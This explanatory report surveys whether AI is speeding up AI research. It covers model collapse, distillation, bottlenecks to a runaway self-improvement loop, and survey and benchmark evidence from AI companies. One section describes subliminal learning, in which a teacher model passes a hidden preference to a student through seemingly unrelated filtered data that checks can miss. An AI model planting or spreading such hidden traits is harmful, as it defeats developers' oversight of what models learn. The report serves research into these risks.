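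Other fields offer slower and less certain feedback. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where progress might depend on costly experiments in the real world. AI research has both fast and slow feedback. An agent can quickly test a change to a training program, but no test can show in advance whether a line of research is worth a year's work. Training of this kind is therefore likely to help least with choosing research questions, where AI is already weakest.

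### Learning from another model

In distillation, a student model trains on the answers of a teacher model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the common case, in which the student is smaller and cheaper to run. The new information comes from the teacher, so a weak student can improve quickly without a program to check answers. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the most advanced models have no stronger model to learn from. Ordinary distillation spreads abilities to cheaper models but does not by itself improve the best ones.

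A model can still learn from a copy of itself if the copy has an advantage. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same weights as the student but also sees a correct solution or other extra information. The student learns to give similar answers without that help. The new information is whatever the teacher saw, but the method can go wrong if the student learns something else instead. Chen and colleagues report that teachers shown a solution write shorter, more direct text, and that students may copy this style without learning to reason better.

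Developers can also train a later model on an earlier model's answers. If nobody selects which answers to use, the later model inherits the earlier one's errors along with its knowledge and adds errors of its own. Repeating this over many generations leads to model collapse.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, first described the effect in detail. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting the real articles and produced some text that the original model never would have. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first models produced more or less plausible text about architecture, but the fifth produced text about something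 translated into more than 100 languages.

Rare things disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions some topic, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it is left out, the next model has nothing to learn it from. Over more generations, even common material becomes less varied.

The simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, in place of a language model. Draw 100 numbers from the curve, calculate their mean and variance (a measure of how spread out they are), and use these to define a new curve. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The calculation measures spread around the sample's own mean, which always lies at least as close to the numbers as the true mean does. The result is therefore slightly too small, by a factor of 99/100 on average, so the expected variance after t rounds is

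0.99^t × the original variance

After 100 rounds, an average of about 37% remains (0.99^100). A few runs that stay wide pull this average up, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random rises and falls multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the starting value. The centre of the curve also wanders, typically by about a tenth of the curve's width (its standard deviation) each round.

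### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, each round replaces all the earlier numbers. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't do this, because new text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

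The same change keeps the bell curve from collapsing. If each new curve is fitted to all the numbers drawn so far, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, because the first 100 numbers stay in the pool and each new batch makes up a smaller share of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models, which fit a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times as large as after one. When the data accumulates instead, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

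Keeping the original data does not fully prevent models from getting worse. In the same study, models that generate faces still declined slowly with accumulated data and stopped producing details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later result that collapse can persist even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has avoided collapse if its error stays below some limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts it as collapse if the model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, which can easily happen even when the error stays below that limit.

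The proportion of real data also matters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if this proportion is high enough. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) on diffusion models, a type often used to generate images, the output remained stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. Developers can control the mix when they generate the synthetic data themselves, but they have much less control over how much AI text they collect from the public web.

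Selecting which outputs to train on can also prevent collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which models trained on synthetic data resumed improving normally with more data once the researchers could verify that data. In the collapse experiments, each model trained on the previous model's unfiltered output, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours attempts that pass a test. The two lines of research are consistent because the test adds information that the model's own output lacks.

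### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pass on its preferences to another model through data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

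*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, and not when all the weights were trained. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size.

The opening instructions also had to be similar in training and in the test. In one case, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched, compared with 9% before training. With no opening instructions, the figure was 13%. One model family, Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

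These results make it less likely that every model trained on another's output inherits its traits without anyone noticing, but they don't rule this out for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models using the company's training service, and OpenAI has not disclosed how that service works. The filter in these experiments worked as intended, letting through only correctly formatted numbers. A check for correct answers could miss a hidden trait in the same way, and a company that trains each model on its predecessor's output might pass the trait on to every later one.

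## What slows the loop

Several things can slow a loop that improves AI software: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips, some tasks still need people, training takes months, and models may lack the data to learn from. Only some of these could prevent a runaway.

### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and others found that industries from farming to drug development need more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. But Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers could multiply far faster than human researchers ever have. Once AI did all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

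The automated workforce would also start out large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day, so those chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

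Whether such a workforce could keep speeding up progress as new ideas get harder to find depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared growth in the number of papers published in each field, their measure of research effort, with growth in the efficiency of the field's algorithms. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Tadepalli lists some of these alongside earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges below come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

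| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but only the estimate for language models has a range that excludes values below 1, and even that range leaves out some sources of error. Counting only papers about language misses useful work from other fields, such as residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count that included more academic research would probably show slower growth in research effort, which would make r higher.

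The estimates of r could also be too high, and that error may be more important. Companies were buying much more compute in the same years, and some software improvements may have worked only because of it. Chan and colleagues warn that r would then be lower if the stock of chips stayed the same. The estimates also measure how efficiently models are trained, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether research brings the same returns in both.

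Chan and colleagues calculated what these estimates would imply after full automation if neither compute nor data limited progress. Their averages across the three fields were 1.40 for λ, the effect of adding research labour, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency would then multiply the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, as it does today, the pace would rise tenfold after about eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months.

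The 17-month estimate depends on an implausible value of λ, since duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and millions of automated researchers would presumably raise that pace immediately.

### Experiments need chips

The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers can do twice as much research with the same chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of spending on AI research goes on compute. If labour accounts for only the other third of what research achieves, we have to divide every estimate of r by three. The value for language models would then fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and all the others would be below 1 too.

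Dividing by three makes an assumption about how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how companies change their mix of staff and compute as relative prices change. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies then use 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress, and at 0 companies need the two in fixed proportions.

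Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On this evidence, σ is about 2.6, so adding many more AI researchers could largely replace adding chips. But the companies' largest models also grew. If useful experiments have to grow with them, the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments relative to the size of frontier models, their estimate of σ was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

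If σ is above 1, a fully automated loop runs away when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, adding more AI researchers eventually contributes almost nothing, and the loop can run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the companies do not publish how they divide their compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for experiments as for training. A different constant ratio would not change the results, but if the ratio shifted over the years, the version with frontier-sized experiments could be badly wrong, because in that version the number of such experiments a company could run never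 changes. The ratio is hard to estimate. If experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, as one estimate has it, the ratio would be nine to one rather than one to three.

Researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from tests on much smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would remove the compute bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests. If experiments stay at a fixed fraction of the largest model's size, even a thousandth, they have to grow as that model grows. More efficient algorithms don't help either, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models in the same proportion.

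Careful thought can replace testing only to the extent that ideas follow patterns. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares research to exploring a landscape. If the height at each point is random, knowing one point reveals nothing about the next, and even a brilliant explorer has to visit them all to find the highest. If the landscape has structure, intelligence can greatly reduce the number of visits. AI research has some structure, or small tests would predict nothing. But the most valuable ideas may be the hardest to predict. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

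A bottleneck can still leave room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which labour and compute are only moderately hard to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster with today's compute. That would be the upper limit, and progress could continue at that pace until new ideas ran out.

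### Gains that appear only at large scale

The stock of chips may also matter because many improvements in efficiency depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that work equally well at any size contributed only about 2.6. The transformer, for example, saves a great deal of compute in a large training run but relatively little in a small one.

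Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only up to a level set by its training compute. While companies keep buying chips, new algorithms keep raising capability and software seems to advance quickly. If companies stop, capability stagnates even if algorithms improve. Forecasts based on past data would then greatly overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

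Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were expanding their runs and had reason to look for such algorithms. A company that expected no more chips would look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, but the past record can't show how much improvement it would find.

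### Tasks AI cannot do

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the project goes 10 times faster. If AI does its part 10 times faster instead of instantly, the project takes 19 days, which is only about 5.3 times faster. If AI can do 99% of the work, the limit is 100 times faster.

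In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks, with every task needed in a fixed amount. Real researchers have some freedom. They can run many cheap automated analyses, say, when they are short of expert judgement. Tadepalli describes this freedom with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, also called σ, and derives the most that research can speed up with unlimited AI labour:

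maximum speed-up = 1 / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and a human-only share of 10% limits research to 10 times its original speed. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit rises to about 370 times. But nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of how AI could automate the wider economy.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. So an explosion doesn't require AI to do every task, as long as the share that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. In October 2026, Tadepalli published a model for calculating how fast that is. The model holds the number of researchers and the stock of chips fixed, while software improves in capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. An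 AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

Neither kind of improvement is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while research waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with no increase in the amount of AI labour. An explosion requires both of these to be above 1:

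efficiency return = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth in research effort)

The efficiency return is much like r, except that Tadepalli gives most weight to the cost of running models. He combines four estimates of past progress and finds that efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year. The number of staff at the leading companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year, so the return is 1.07, which is very close to the threshold. But the four estimates disagree widely. The return would be about 1.4 using only the estimate based on the falling price of running models, and about 0.1 using only the 2.6-fold gain that works at every scale.

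Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than extra training compute. He uses the times that skilled people took on METR's tasks to gauge how much research work consists of long tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not do before. Software progress alone would then remove more than two-thirds of the remaining human-only work each year, which makes the capability return 3.45.

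This return is uncertain. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Research projects can last months, and the work left for humans may be of a different kind, such as choosing which question to ask. Either using a different cut-off for the METR data or setting σ to 0 would lower the return to about 1.4, and doing both would lower it to about 0.5.

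Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs, which therefore ended in an explosion. In another 37%, only the efficiency return was too low, and in 7%, only the capability return was. In the remaining 7%, both were too low. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that may be wrong.

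The simulations are more useful for identifying the most important thing to measure, which is the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure this rate much better than outsiders can.

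The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training. Tadepalli estimates that counting experimental compute as part of research effort would raise the growth in effort by about a third, which would lower the efficiency return to 0.8. Other omitted factors could make an explosion more likely. AI might choose research directions better than any human, but the model counts this only as an efficiency gain on a single task. Because the model assumes that some work always remains human-only, it can't cover what would happen after full automation.

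### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe how AI could make real discoveries and still run out of them. People and robots pick apples from the same tree. People can reach every apple, while the robots are cheaper but can reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, and P and R measure the effort of people and robots, then

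share of apples left = h × e^(−P−R) + (1−h) × e^(−P)

If robots can reach only 40% of the apples (h = 0.4) and they pick alone, an effort of 3 leaves 62% of the apples, and doubling it to 6 still leaves 60%. If only people pick, an effort of 1 leaves 37%, and doubling it leaves 14%. A robot can therefore match one person for a while, but adding a second robot won't match the work of two people. Cunningham and Shetty judged that the agents of March 2026 could advance a well-studied piece of software by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agents again would not have produced the same gain.

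Their best example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 improvements. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21% and has since spread to models with hundreds of billions of weights. Two improvements that AI contributed used standard programming tricks and cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

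Cunningham and colleagues report that METR later measured the pattern in the same contest. It cost about $2,500 in human labour to speed up the training by 1%. An agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress more or less stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run in the summer of 2026, and newer models can presumably get further.

In this model, each generation of AI brings a one-time jump, and then progress returns to the human pace until the next generation arrives. Frequent releases could make a series of jumps look like steady acceleration. The model doesn't account for new easy gains that human discoveries may create for agents.

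The model still allows a runaway, because improvements to AI software produce more capable agents, which can then find harder improvements. Progress sustains itself if each gain in capability lets agents find enough improvements to produce a larger gain. This depends on how many moderately difficult improvements remain undiscovered, which nobody knows. Cunningham and Shetty expect the number to vary between areas of AI development. Agents can cheaply try thousands of changes to a prompt or scaffold, but the initial training of a large model may offer fewer easy improvements, since testing whether an idea works at full scale is slow and expensive.

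### Training takes time

Even a workforce of millions has to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual equations set no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in those equations an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly.

Training runs are probably the longest delay, and Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. Meanwhile, companies can improve an existing model several times with further training or a better scaffold, although nobody knows how much they can gain this way.

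More efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs, as Forethought argues. But a company can use the same gains to train a better model instead, and if it always used all of them that way, its runs would never get shorter.

### Data from people and from the world

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write training examples, but they may struggle once a model is better than they are. Synthetic data can replace some human data where a program can check the answers.

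Whether a shortage of data would slow software progress depends on where past gains came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, some of that progress will be hard to repeat, because a company gains much less from filtering its web text a second time. But companies can keep making new exercises for later stages of training, and AI can help. Other researchers argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

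AI research produces plenty of data, since agents can run experiments and measure the results. The loop could therefore continue while models improved little at work with slow or unclear feedback. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities. It might bring rapid advances in programming and mathematics but much less change in the rest of the economy. The acceleration might not stay narrow, because an automated researcher could discover how models can learn a new job from very few examples.

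### Which frictions could stop it

Long training runs mainly delay the loop by limiting the number of model generations in a year, but each generation can still be much better than the last. A shortage of human data would also slow the loop and might restrict what the resulting models can do, but it would probably not stop AI research from improving AI research.

Tasks that AI can't do would cause only a delay if AI kept learning to do them quickly enough. If some essential part of the work stayed human, such as deciding which results to trust, the speed-up would eventually reach a limit. Similarly, in the apple-picking argument, each new generation of AI can find improvements that the last one couldn't reach, but the loop stalls if there are too few of them to produce the next generation.

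If r is below 1, new ideas getting harder to find would prevent a runaway, though progress would slow only gradually. Published estimates of r lean slightly towards a runaway, as long as compute for experiments does not limit progress.

That condition may well not hold. If experiments have to get larger as frontier models do in order to stay useful, adding AI researchers can't make up for a lack of chips, and a loop that runs on software alone will stop accelerating even if r is well above 1. A company could get past this limit by buying more chips, but its progress would then depend on how quickly it could get them.

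## Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

AI can make researchers faster without making research much faster, if they spend the time they save waiting for experiments. Models can also improve faster for reasons other than AI's help, such as a larger supply of chips. People often treat figures for how fast researchers work, how fast research advances and how fast models improve as interchangeable. Whether a runaway has begun depends on how much faster research becomes each time models improve, which none of these figures shows by itself.

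### How much faster people work

In early 2025, METR ran the most careful study of working speed. Experienced open-source developers worked through a set of tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. With AI they took about 20% longer on average, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is now out of date, because today's agents are far better than the models those developers used. Their misjudgment still matters, because most later figures come from asking people how much faster they have become.

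In a METR survey of technical workers published in May 2026, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic staff reported larger gains when the company polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, not work they took on because AI had made it easier. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

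Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* how Anthropic had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised a smaller survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

Anthropic also counts merged code, a measure that does not depend on anyone's impressions. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The company warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality.

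A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and code and everything else they do count equally. In the standard economic model for this case, output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. But AI tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same job, the gain falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is of little use to research, such as product features and tools that nobody would have written by hand, the gain falls to about 1.5. The line count is therefore compatible with both METR's survey and a somewhat larger gain.

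### From faster people to faster research

Researchers who work twice as fast do not double the pace of research unless they can also run twice as many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, doubling labour productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, and quadrupling it by a factor of 2.1. The exponents are rough assumptions, but in any formula where experiments matter, progress speeds up by less than labour productivity rises.

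Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its overall pace have risen during 2026. In April the company put the speedup at well under a factor of 2. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which readers could easily have taken to mean much less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

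Some well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### How much faster models improve

METR's time horizon for AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for recent models, which means tenfold growth in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month rate.

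The change began before AI did much AI research. Anthropic's examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed 90-minute tasks a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. By these figures, the length of the tasks Claude could manage doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. For most of the first year, Claude Code did not exist and Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

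The measure is also least reliable for the newest models. When METR (2026) revised the measure in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. By the spring, Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours was close to the longest that METR could measure.

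The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't rely on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

METR staff used Anthropic's version of this index while working inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This acceleration comes on top of the 2024 speed-up, since nearly all of the earlier period falls after it. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified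 tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

A single jump could explain part of the rise. Mythos Preview scored well above the previous trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was close to it. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit one jump with no change in pace, but argues that the internal models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. That is a smaller acceleration than METR's headline figure.

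### The fall in pretraining loss

The steepest recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of its training. Developers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is 47%.

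In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to these data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

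The factor of seven is so high in large part because the loss fell slowly in the earlier period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 in about a year, but it would have taken more than three and a half years at the earlier period's rate of 0.022 a year. So the loss seems to have hardly changed between GPT-4 and early 2026.

This fits an explanation posted on the forum LessWrong in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research to a single model around March 2026, and used its accumulated computing power for several larger runs. gw offers this as the explanation to beat, not as a certainty. It is also consistent with expectations at OpenAI, where Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing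 to it, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports. If the 2026 decline came mostly from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a decline driven by AI doing the research should continue.

Lower loss is also only one source of better models. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning later in training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also cautions that the curve leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35%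 to 75%). Loss falling seven times as fast therefore does not mean that models are improving seven times as fast.

### Methods, chips and staff

New training methods are the best explanation for the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI notes that it coincided with the first reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up around that time on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that setting. Models seem to have improved faster mainly at what companies trained them to do. Part of the speedup could also be temporary. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute and could grow very quickly for a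 while, but once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

Chips are harder to rule out as a cause of the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But training compute does not include the chips that Anthropic uses to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If AI doubles the productivity of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute, the pace of progress doubles under Greenblatt's formula, but AI alone would have made it only 1.5 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

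It is fair to count those chips as part of AI's effect on Anthropic, since AI's usefulness was the reason to buy them. But progress that needs extra chips is not runaway self-improvement.

Staff growth can explain an acceleration only if hiring has sped up, because a workforce growing at a steady rate gives steady progress at best. METR had Anthropic's headcount figures when it made its 80% estimate.

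AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but the best estimates of how much it adds differ by a factor of four. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. If they are improving 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for half of the extra pace, AI has raised it to 1.2 times.

### How strong the loop would have to be

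Even a doubled pace could come from a loop that amplifies human work and then levels off. To find out which kind of loop this is, Cunningham and colleagues split one trip around it into three steps and multiplied their strengths. Progress sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, which is close to what earlier sections called r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, a weighted average of staff and chips, also triples, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

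They measure capability in ECI points. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, so the last step has a strength of 6.5.

The remaining, middle step is how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, capability rises by 0.065 of a point. If each point adds 15.4% to research effort, effort then rises by 1%, and with a return of 1, that brings another 1% of efficiency, which equals the gain that started the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its research more than about 15% more productive.

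Nobody has directly measured how much each point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from past progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If research effort has quadrupled since then, as the staff poll suggests, each point added about 9% (ln 4 / 16).

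| Growth in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's poll) | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 8-fold (Anthropic's merged code) | 0.13 | 0.84 |
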